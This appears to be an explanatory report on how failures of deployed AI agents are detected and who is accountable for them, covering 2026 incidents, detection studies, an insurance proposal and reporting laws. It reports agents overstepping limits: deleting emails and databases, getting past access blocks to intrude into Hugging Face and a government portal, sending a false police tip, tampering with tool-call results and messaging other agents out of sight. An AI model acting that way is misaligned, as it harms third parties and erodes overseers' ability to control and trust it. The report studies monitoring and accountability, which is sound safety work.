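| February | OpenClaw deleted more than 200 of Summer Yue's emails | Yue, the user | None; she was watching | Within its access, but against her instruction |
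| 26 February | Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club's database | The site's owner | About an hour at most | Within its access |
| From April | Three Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during tests | Anthropic, in late July | Up to three months or so | Exceeded |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an Australian government portal | Apparently OpenAI, which told the agency on 10 September | 84 days until the agency knew | Exceeded |
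| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents intruded into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July | OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began | Exceeded |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip | Anthropic, on 28 September | 72 days; the police knew after 81 | Within its access |
| Reported 4 August | A model took unauthorised actions in a UK AI Security Institute test | The institute | Contained within an hour | Internet access was intentional; the actions exceeded its authority |

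In seven of the eight cases, the people who built or ran the agent seem to have noticed the failure first, but not always quickly. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the police tip and about seven months to find the January intrusion. Yue noticed quickly because she was watching her inbox, the institute because it was running its own test, and the owner of DataTalks.Club because he had lost his own database. In the slow cases, the failure affected somebody else, and nothing stopped working at the company behind the agent.

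An agent that exceeds its access isn't necessarily noticed sooner. The AI Incident Database reports that an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics portal and wrote files to an internal server. Officials are not aware that it reached any personal Medicare information. The portal's operators could have counted and investigated each block, but the agency learned of the intrusion from OpenAI twelve weeks later.

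Hugging Face noticed its intruder much faster. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that it went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI later contacted the company to take responsibility, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* OpenAI's employees had been unaware of the intrusion for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Hugging Face could defend its own systems during that time, but only OpenAI could switch the agents off.

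Anthropic found three of its own intrusions in a review that began on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the January intrusion in August, when they were assembling transcripts for the independent evaluator METR and came across a set that the review had overlooked. Both discoveries came from people going back through old records for reasons other than an alarm.

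Eight cases can't show how often the responsible party is the first to notice a failure. Most of the dates come from organisations that chose to publish them. A website owner who deleted a strange form submission and never learned that an agent had sent it wouldn't appear in the table. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert, interviewed by Reuters, who suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents they haven't detected or disclosed.

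### The false police tip

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly chosen, real web pages and then carried them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in and submitted the site's tip form.

In the message, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the supposed witness recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" around a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page contained no description of a suspect. The message also asked the police to get in touch, although the model had left the optional name and contact fields blank.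 Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change that view.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. These rules make sense for an agent using unfamiliar websites, and they cover much of what could go wrong on a shopping or banking site. A police tip needs no account or payment, and a few sentences of text don't look destructive, but the harm came from what they would mean to the person reading them.

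UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, suggests that Anthropic had told the model to stop before the final submission. Search Engine Journal reports that this instruction belonged to a different evaluation, in which Haiku 4.5 submitted several forms because it predicted that another confirmation page would follow. The difference matters for prevention because the model failed to follow a rule in that evaluation, whereas nobody had written the rule in the police case.

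No alarm fired, most likely because nothing in the run looked abnormal. The website accepted the form as it would from any visitor, and the model had not used a stolen credential or been refused anything. At the time, Anthropic's automated reviews covered only a sample of transcripts from most evaluations. Even the live classifier that Anthropic announced at the end of August might have let the tip through, because this test used the internet by design and the model wasn't trying to escape.

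The police department could also have caught the failure early, because a person there normally reviews each tip before passing it on. The form's email went to the spam folder, and nobody read it. The police haven't explained why. The spam filter kept a false lead from reaching detectives in a murder case, but it also meant that the only outsiders who might have noticed something was wrong never saw the tip.

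Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the department hadn't known about it until then, and found it in the website's records. In its public statement, the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Detection took 72 of the 81 days between the submission and the police being told, so even if Anthropic had called them on 28 September, they would have gone more than ten weeks without knowing.

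According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic ended the test process responsible for the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also stopped some other tests, moved some offline and redesigned others to avoid real websites. It has cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its safety and monitoring measures are reliable.

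The cutoff would have prevented the tip. It is less clear that Anthropic's planned changes to training would have, because they respond mainly to what the company calls persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. In the police case, no restriction blocked the model. UA.News adds that when Anthropic tried the reported actions again, new tools blocked all of them. This is a useful check, but the company already knew which actions to look for.

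Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of behaviour that had "minimal real-world impact". That describes the outcome fairly, but Anthropic can't take credit for the police department's spam filter, which caught the email. If the email had reached the inbox, a detective might have spent hours looking for a witness who didn't exist, with no easy way to find that out because the contact fields were blank.

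### Twenty-two silent failures

The police tip went unnoticed because nobody was looking. *When Errors Become Narratives* examines a personal assistant that had extensive automated checks. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, runs the assistant, which is built on OpenClaw. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material, summarise it and send digests to Wu's messaging apps. By June 2026 the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour.

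Wu documented 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June in which the system was failing or had failed while every automated indicator looked healthy. These silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the output as a user caught about 70% of them, for instance by noticing that a digest seemed shallow or hadn't arrived.

In the shortest incident, the agent saved notes in a file whose name the software reserved for its own use. Because the file was no longer empty, the software instructed the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement whenever nothing needed attention. Another program deleted that acknowledgement before delivery. Each component worked as designed, but for 13 hours every message Wu sent got an empty reply.

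The 60-day failure happened because the operating system had denied the backup job permission to write to an external disk. It had also denied permission to the tools Wu used to investigate, and the system recorded their empty output as normal. A company that relies on recovery could lose its backups in the same way and find out only when it needed one.

In four incidents, the system turned an error into believable content, which Wu calls a fail-plausible failure. In one of them, a malformed character broke a request, and a logging mistake put the resulting error messages where the next step expected summaries of Wu's notes. The model was asked to find themes in this material and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which Wu received as a routine digest. No such crisis existed, and the real intrusion at Hugging Face came weeks later. A check that the digest had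 gone out on time would have passed.

Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see how well the automated audit had performed. The audit as it stood before each incident would have fully caught none of them and given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases it missed the failure because it had no check of the relevant kind. With the checks Wu added afterwards, it largely or fully blocked repeats of 13 of the 15. An audit like this is valuable for preventing repeat failures, but it provides little reassurance about new ones.

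Wu studied only silent failures, so the 70% figure leaves out failures that tests caught in time. The result shows that the 4,286 tests missed these 22 problems, not that they were useless. The study also leaves out failures that were still silent when it ended, so the true range of durations may extend beyond 60 days.

Wu was also both the operator and the user. Having built the system, Wu knew what a good digest looks like, could read the logs, and was far more likely to notice a failure than an ordinary customer. Wu also acknowledges being unusually attentive. When Wu noticed a problem as a user, the person responsible for the system knew immediately. In a company, a customer would notice the same problem and might complain, ignore it or leave. The study therefore supports reading an agent's output, but it also suggests that customers will be the first to notice many failures if no employee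 reads it.

### Public incidents without an alarm

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives a similar impression from a wider but shallower collection of 36 publicly documented failures of AI and other automated systems, labelled using court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own reports. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert fired, and the failure was discovered through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

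| Type of failure | Public incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as an overloaded server | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Integration, such as outdated search results | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Model drift, such as an unannounced change by the provider | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
| Evaluation, where the measuring system itself is at fault | 5 | 5 | 30 days |

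The order is plausible. An overloaded server returns errors that ordinary monitoring counts, while an invented citation arrives promptly and in the right format.

Evaluation failures are silent by Bajaj's definition, and without them the share of silent failures falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. Few of the cases involve agents that act through tools. The cases include a chatbot that misinformed an Air Canada passenger, a lawyer's brief with invented cases and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999. A second person checked how Bajaj had classified 20 incidents by type, but apparently not whether each was silent. The medians may include some of the 14 composite cases that Bajaj constructed to fill gaps. The severity figures in the same table clearly include some, since 71% of four infrastructure incidents isn't a whole number.

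Bajaj's definition is more useful than the percentage. Let *M* be the set of measurements that a team has in use. A failure is detectable under *M* if

at least one measurement in *M* leaves its normal range while the system is failing

If no measurement detects a failure, the team is blind to it. The blindness is incidental if some other available measurement would have revealed the failure, and structural if none could. Bajaj considers the blindness incidental for most of the integration, drift and evaluation failures in the collection. A team can fix that kind by adding a measurement. The blindness in the police tip case looks incidental too. A count of the forms that the model submitted to outside websites would have been above zero on the first day, if anyone had kept one.

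### Errors without an error message

The agent itself might notice when something goes wrong and report it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this by tampering with agents' tools. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading, for a total of 1,920 trials. In most trials, Kraishan introduced one fault partway through. Three kinds of fault produced an error message because a tool timed out, had disappeared or rejected a renamed parameter. In the fourth kind, the tool gave no error message and returned a believable but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent.

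| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |
| A wrong value without an error message | 374 | 58.8% |
| An explicit error message | 936 | 91.3% |

The detection rate was about 32 points lower when no error message appeared. Agents sometimes report problems when nothing is wrong, and the first row shows how often. Compared with that baseline, an error message raised the rate by 64.5 points, while a wrong value raised it by 32.

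Kraishan also tried instructing one pair of models to check after every call whether the result was as expected. Detection of wrong values barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults less often than their simpler counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, although they were more likely to change their next step.

The models are well behind today's best, and a stronger one might spot more wrong values. Kraishan also counted a fault as noticed only if the agent wrote about it, so faults it noticed but didn't mention count as misses. That is the right way to count for a deployer, since nobody can respond to a problem the agent doesn't mention. The experiment concerns faults in tools rather than harmful actions, but it shows why an agent's report that all went well is weak evidence.

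### Alarms that work without the agent

The deployer's alarms should therefore use data that doesn't come from the agent. Suppose the refund shop's order system wrongly lists a $100 order as $130. The agent refunds $130, which is under its $200 limit, and reports success. An alarm based on the agent's report would miss the error, but one that compares each refund with the payment service's record of the customer's original payment would detect it immediately.

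An alarm's route also has to keep working during the failure. Wu's system once lost its message gateway for nine hours even though three alarms existed. A quiet-hours setting had silenced both notification channels, including the one for emergencies. A second program logged a warning but notified nobody. A third restarted the gateway and reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu now requires warnings about the gateway to travel by a route that doesn't depend on it.

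Monitors can fail too. One of Wu's monitoring scripts crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing was checking that it was running. The monitor now updates a file at regular intervals, so an independent job can raise an alarm if the file gets too old.

A check that does nothing gives the same result as one that finds no problems, so the only way to know that a check works is to cause the failure it is supposed to detect. Wu deliberately breaks each rule that a new check should enforce, confirms that the check fires and then reverses the change. Once, the check didn't fire, and Wu discovered that 67 existing checks had been running empty code, and passing, for months.

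The refund shop could run such a test on a Saturday night. Without warning the engineer on duty, a member of the finance team would send a second $200 refund for the same order to a test account and time how long it takes someone to disable the agent's token. Because the test covers every step from the payment to the person who responds, it may reveal, for example, that the alarm fired within a minute but went to an employee who had left the company.

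### Readers, and people who can act

Planted failures test only the alarms that somebody thought to build. For problems nobody has imagined, Wu's best detector was a weekly half-hour spent reading the system's messages as a user would. Wu considers whether the alerts are mostly noise, how late messages arrive, how informative they are and how good the replies are, and allows no coding during the session. These sessions kept finding more silent failures than the automated checks did.

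In a company, this work should fall to staff who know what a good result looks like and didn't build the agent. If the refund agent closes 5,000 cases a week and an employee reads 50 at random, the employee has a 92% chance of seeing at least one bad case when 5% are bad, but a 1% chance when only one case is bad. Reading at random therefore suits faults that recur. To catch an isolated action like the police tip, staff would have to start with rare and consequential actions, such as anything the agent sends to an organisation it hasn't dealt with before.

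A model can do some of the reading. Wu added one that checks the previous day's messages for faults, and it found real ones, including an invented claim and two bugs in its own code. It also wrongly flagged a message as cut short because it had received only an incomplete sample. Such a model is useful as an extra reader, but it has the weaknesses of any monitor that resembles the system it checks.

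Whoever notices the problem then has to reach someone with the power to stop the agent. In one of Wu's incidents, a component logged that it had switched to a fallback mode, and nobody read the line for five days. In another, an evening digest failed two days running because other jobs had used up a free quota. Wu received the alert but couldn't act on it, because three programs in turn had each dropped part of the explanation, leaving the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway".

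Bajaj lists alerts that reach the wrong team, or no team, as a separate type of failure, though the collection contains no public example. Rawat's misfiled security incident comes close, since the company had the information for days before its security team heard of it. An alert should therefore name the agent, the action and the likely cause, and go to a person who can revoke the agent's credentials. If that person doesn't respond within a set time, the alert should go to another.

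People outside the organisation that deploys an agent also need a way to report its failures. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent was in its systems but not whose it was, and the Philadelphia police would have had no one to ask about an anonymous tip. An agent that contacts other organisations could identify its deployer and give an address where a person reads complaints. This won't help against an agent that hides its origin, but it could save weeks when the failure is an ordinary mistake.

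### Two measures to keep

A team can track its progress with two figures. One is the share of incidents that the people responsible found before users or outsiders did:

internal share = incidents first noticed by the responsible team ÷ all known incidents

The other is time to detection, measured from the harmful action until someone able to respond learns of it. Wu argues that every incident report should include how long the failure went unnoticed and who finally noticed it. Those details and the date of the action are enough to calculate both figures.

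The following record for the refund shop is invented.

| Incident in the last quarter | First to notice | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service unavailable | Engineer, from an alert | 4 minutes |
| Replies sent without the refund amount | Staff member reading replies | 2 hours |
| Duplicate refunds to 12 customers | Finance team, from the accounts | 14 hours |
| Replies in the wrong language | Staff member reading replies | 3 days |
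| Report of a kettle that caught fire, closed as an ordinary refund | The customer, in a second email | 6 days |

The shop detected four of the five incidents (80%) internally, and the median time to detection was 14 hours. Neither figure shows that the shop took longest to learn of the one incident that could have killed someone. It should report the most severe incidents separately and give the longest delay as well as the median.

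Neither figure is reliable on its own. In the table of 2026 cases, the people behind the agent seem to have noticed the failure first in seven of eight, an internal share of 88%, but some took months. A team could also raise its internal share by recording every trivial fault its own monitors find, or by making it hard for customers to complain.

Both figures also leave out incidents that nobody has found. Planted failures give a rough idea of how many there are. Suppose the shop plants 20 over a quarter and its staff detect 15, a rate of 75%. If they found 12 real incidents in the same period, and real incidents are as easy to detect as planted ones, then

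estimated total = 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16

so about four remain undiscovered. With only 20 planted failures the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 51% to 91%, which puts the total anywhere from 13 to 24. It is probably also too low, because people plant the kinds of failure they can imagine, and the audit in Wu's system missed most of its incidents precisely because nobody had imagined them.

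Better detection can make the figures look worse for a while. Anthropic's discovery of the January intrusion added a seven-month delay to its record. A team that judged itself by the average delay of the incidents it found each month would have a reason not to look for old ones. It is fairer to group incidents by the date of the action and update each group as more are found. The newest group will always look good at first, because any failure from last week that the team has already found took at most a week to find.

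## Who has to answer for what the agent did?

A team is more likely to look for failures if somebody has to answer for missing them. The parts of an agent usually come from several companies, and each may assume that another is watching for failures. The PocketOS deletion involved Anthropic's model, Cursor's coding tool, PocketOS's stray token and Railway's handling of backups, so each company could point to another's mistake.

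*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023), an OpenAI white paper, describes this problem using three roles. The model developer trains the model, the system deployer builds and runs the larger system around it, and the user starts the agent and gives it a goal. One company may have several roles or share a role with others. Because more than one party could have prevented a given harm, each can blame the others, and one of them may be held responsible for harm it couldn't reasonably have prevented.

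The researchers argue that at least one person, company or other legal body should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated, so that somebody has an incentive to prevent it. Holding only the AI system accountable would not be enough. They want developers, deployers and users to agree on baseline practices, so that people can work out who is accountable by asking who departed from them. They make no firm recommendation on how to divide accountability.

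### One wrong purchase

In the white paper's example, a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The second column below gives the paper's suggestions for preventing the purchase. The third is an analysis of what each party could have seen.

| Party | How it could have prevented the purchase | What it could have seen |
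|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow users' goals more reliably | The model's request to buy a ticket, if the developer hosts the model and reviews such requests |
| Deployer | Block purchases that the user hasn't approved | The user's instruction and the proposed ticket, before payment |
| User | Refuse to let an unreliable agent spend money | A notice from the deployer, or else the charge on the card |
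| Airline | Require a person to confirm the purchase | An ordinary booking, with no sign of the cheesecake |

The deployer should have the first duty to notice a mismatch between the instruction and the purchase, because it is best placed to compare them before payment. The developer can correct a tendency in the model that no single deployer could fix, if it hears about similar purchases from many deployers.

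Shavit and colleagues also want deployers to give users a ledger of the agent's actions. They add that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. For the plane ticket, a ledger entry would have helped only if the user read it while the airline still allowed a refund.

### OpenAI's division of duties in 2026

OpenAI's enterprise guide assigns responsibility according to who operates each part. If a company runs an agent on its own infrastructure, it manages the runtime, credentials and access controls, while the model provider runs the model and processes the data sent to it. If a provider runs the agent platform and harness, it takes on more of the responsibility for securing the service and keeping customers separate. The customer still decides who may start the agent, what it may access and when a person must approve an action.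 If the platform stores credentials, it must protect them and enforce the access they give, but the customer must restrict and check that access.

In either arrangement, the guide holds whoever deployed the agent responsible for the outcome. This is clearer than the 2023 proposal. It also helps outsiders, because a customer with a complaint knows which shop issued a refund but probably not which model the shop uses. The rule suits OpenAI too, since it sells models and platforms to deployers. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a company paying $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000, even if its agent caused more damage than that.

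### What an accountable owner needs

The consultancy Thoughtworks wants a named person, not a committee, a vendor or the model, in charge of every agent in production. Huang reports in an essay that only 28% of organisations can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor, but doesn't explain how this was measured.

The inventory of agents should list each agent's owner by name, beside the agent's purpose and access. An agent that works around the clock needs more than one named contact. New York's new AI law requires large developers to give the state a first, second and third contact, and an ordinary deployer could give its own staff and customers a similar list.

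The owner also needs to see the logs without asking the engineers who built the agent. The records should be enough to answer a question OpenAI suggests, "under whose authority did the agent perform this work?" If another company runs the platform, the deployer should find out which records it will receive, and how quickly, before signing the contract.

The owner must be able to stop the agent and revoke its credentials without first getting permission. A head of customer service who has to reach a director before halting refunds on a Saturday can't do the job. OpenAI also advises deployers to write down what must happen before an agent resumes work, which protects the owner from pressure to restart it too soon.

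Finally, the owner should be required to tell the people affected within a set time. Anthropic informed the Philadelphia police nine days after it found the false tip. A useful notice would include what the agent did and when, what the recipient should check or undo, and the name of someone who can answer questions.

The evidence that naming an owner speeds up detection is only indirect. Anthropic was plainly responsible for the test that produced the police tip, yet it took ten weeks to find the tip. Naming an owner can save time once somebody has noticed a problem, because the report goes straight to a person who can act. But it won't get the problem noticed sooner unless the owner's duties include looking for failures, for example by reading samples of the agent's work and planting faults.

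### Amazon's disputed outage

Companies may disagree with outsiders about whether an agent was at fault. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* summarises the newspaper's February 2026 report on a 13-hour AWS outage in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make the changes that caused the outage. A senior AWS employee called this outage and another one "small but entirely foreseeable".

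Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. Amazon also called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false, and later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company.

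These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment, and a role with excessive permissions would explain how it could. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon's AI tools had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production. Wang and colleagues, however, write that a two-person rule already existed.

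Amazon is right that people are responsible for configuring a role correctly. But "user error" draws attention to one employee and away from the managers who decided how the company would use the agent. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for the coding tool. Amazon built the agent, deployed it and employed its users, so it was responsible whether the user or the agent made the error. The distinction matters more to companies that buy Kiro, because by Amazon's reasoning a similar failure at their company could be their fault.

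Amazon doesn't say in its rebuttal how long detection took. The lack of customer inquiries doesn't show that staff noticed quickly, since customers may not check a spending report for days.

Amazon had further trouble in March, when four serious incidents hit its retail website in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) linked the crashes to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki.

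### Reporting laws and the companies they cover

Most of the new US laws on AI incidents don't apply to ordinary deployers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers frontier developers, meaning those who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrites the state's RAISE Act, uses the same definition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. A shop that only uses such a model has no reporting duty under either law. MultiState (2025) also notes that SB 53 places its requirements on developers, not on businesses that use AI to deal with customers.

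Both laws also define a critical safety incident narrowly, as one of four kinds of event. The first is death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The second is death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

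The PocketOS deletion was far below these thresholds. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face either, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

Illinois has passed a similar law, which goes further than the other two by requiring independent audits (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the law's reporting deadlines.

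| Law | Who must comply | Deadline for reporting an incident | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours after learning enough to believe it occurred | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027; annual audits from 1 January 2028 |

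All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California and New York, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a safety framework as well as report incidents.

In California and New York, the time limit for reporting a covered incident starts when the developer discovers it, not when it happens. If an incident occurred on 1 March and the developer discovered it on 1 June, the report would be due by 4 June in New York and 16 June in California. New York's 72 hours start once the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion, but in either state a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report them.

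OpenAI has proposed a partial remedy. It wants SB 53 to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November 2026 California recommended legislation that would include ongoing oversight of developers.

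These laws give the public and victims a limited role. California and New York provide for reports from the public, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* already links to a portal for them. The state must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. The reporting provisions require developers to report to the authorities but not to tell victims. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that only the state attorneys general can enforce the three laws, so a victim can't sue for a breach. New York can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its law also leaves them free to argue that somebody else caused the harm.

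### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to developers and deployers. Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026.

The first test of these powers may concern the summer's intrusions. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that the Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, whether any affected European companies, and how both developers have changed their risk assessments.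 The Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market, which poses a legal difficulty. A breach could cost a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 26 applies to organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. They must give competent people the authority to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. If they find a serious incident, they must tell the provider and the authorities. These duties resemble the owner's duties described above, but they would not usually cover an agent that settles complaints about late parcels.

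The Act as passed in 2024 applies most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A deployer should check the current text of the Act before relying on either timetable.

### Ordinary law and voluntary guidance

Deployers outside these special laws can still be liable under ordinary ones. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada refused his claim because its policy didn't allow that, and it argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812,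 including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind courts, but it shows that a deployer may gain little by treating its software as a separate party.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out a similar argument by defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system. They can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to small shops as well as large developers. It doesn't decide which of them should pay, and defendants may still dispute whether their system caused the harm or argue that someone else shares the fault.

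A vendor may have to answer alongside the deployer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court allowed a claim that Workday, which supplies hiring software, had acted as an employer's agent by performing hiring tasks for it. Thoughtworks stresses that the court decided only whether the case could proceed, not whether Workday was liable.

Thoughtworks also distinguishes the authority a company gives an agent from the authority outsiders can reasonably believe it has. An agent's title, email address or place in a workflow can create that belief. US law recognises contracts that software forms without a person reviewing each step. If OpenAI's invoice agent renewed the document-signing subscription, the vendor might be able to hold the company to the renewal, even if nobody there had authorised it. The outcome would depend on the facts and the governing law.

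In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI that covers ordinary deployers. It advises them to assess and limit risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help end users take responsibility. Huang objects that it still relies largely on identifying risky actions or points for intervention in advance.

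### A deposit behind each promise

A lawsuit is a slow way to recover a small loss, and the company that caused the loss often holds the evidence. Hua and colleagues propose verifiable agent insurance, in which an agent's provider promises specific behaviour and deposits money that users can claim if the agent behaves otherwise.

A promise has to be a rule that a program can check, such as that the agent will email only people on a list. The researchers built five kinds of rule, which cover permission for destructive actions, the scope of the work, payments, recipients of data, and the number or total size of actions. The provider records the rule and the payout on a blockchain, a shared ledger that it can't secretly change, and deposits a reserve there. With a reserve of 1 unit of cryptocurrency and a payout of 0.1, it could pay ten claims before adding more.

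As the agent works, the harness records each tool call, including what the agent asked the tool to do and the result. After each record, the software signs a digital fingerprint of everything so far and sends it to the user. If the log were changed later, it would no longer match the fingerprint. This matters because agents may tamper with evidence. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, which found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

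A user who notices a breach files a claim and puts down a bond. The provider has three days to send the full log to an independent verifier, which compares it with the fingerprints and checks the rule. If the agent broke the promise, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If it didn't, the provider keeps the bond. The user also wins if the log is missing or altered, so the provider gains nothing by withholding or changing it.

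In tests, the scheme detected a violation in 451 of the 709 runs that contained one (63.6%). When agents had to record permissions and other security information in a structured form, the figure rose to 566 (79.8%). The scheme raised false alarms in about 7% of runs without a violation.

Results varied widely around the average. The scheme caught 92% to 94% of successful prompt-injection attacks, but only 16% to 19% of runs in which customer-service agents broke a policy. Better records raised the customer-service figures to between 58% and 63%. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds should expect results closer to the customer-service figures. Language models labelled the customer-service runs, and they agreed with human reviewers on 27 of a sample of 30.

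Hua and colleagues then considered nine reported incidents.

| What the agent did | Promise that might apply | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a live database at Replit | Permission before destructive actions | The provider must have listed the database tool as destructive |
| Deleted Summer Yue's emails | Permission before destructive actions | If the agent used a shell, the log would show the command but not the emails |
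| Erased a user's home folder | Permission before destructive actions | The rule can check approval of the command, but not which files it deletes |
| Opened a hidden connection and mined cryptocurrency at Alibaba | Connections only to approved computers | The rule misses connections that the agent opens inside a shell |
| Passed messages to other OpenAI agents through a software repository | Read-only use of the repository | A simple list of approved destinations would have allowed it |
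| Sent an attacker about $150,000 in tokens | Payment cap or approved recipients | The log must contain the amount and recipient |
| Sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 after a request for about $320 | Payment cap or approved recipients | The log must contain the amount and recipient |
| Uploaded a workbook to a public website | Approved destinations for data | The current software can't extract a destination from arbitrary code |
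| Published an article attacking a programmer who had rejected its code | None | The program can't judge whether an article is defamatory |

The scheme couldn't cover the last case at all, because only a registered party to the session can file a claim and the programmer wasn't the agent's user. Defining defamation more precisely wouldn't fully solve that problem. The Philadelphia police and Hugging Face would have had the same difficulty. The scheme can prove a failure but doesn't detect it, so even a registered user has to notice the breach before filing a claim.

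### Can liability pay for earlier detection?

Critics of liability point out that it applies only after the harm is done. A payment can't make a leaked medical record private again, and a small company may go bankrupt before it can compensate everyone. Supporters reply that the prospect of paying gives a company a reason to spend money on monitoring beforehand.

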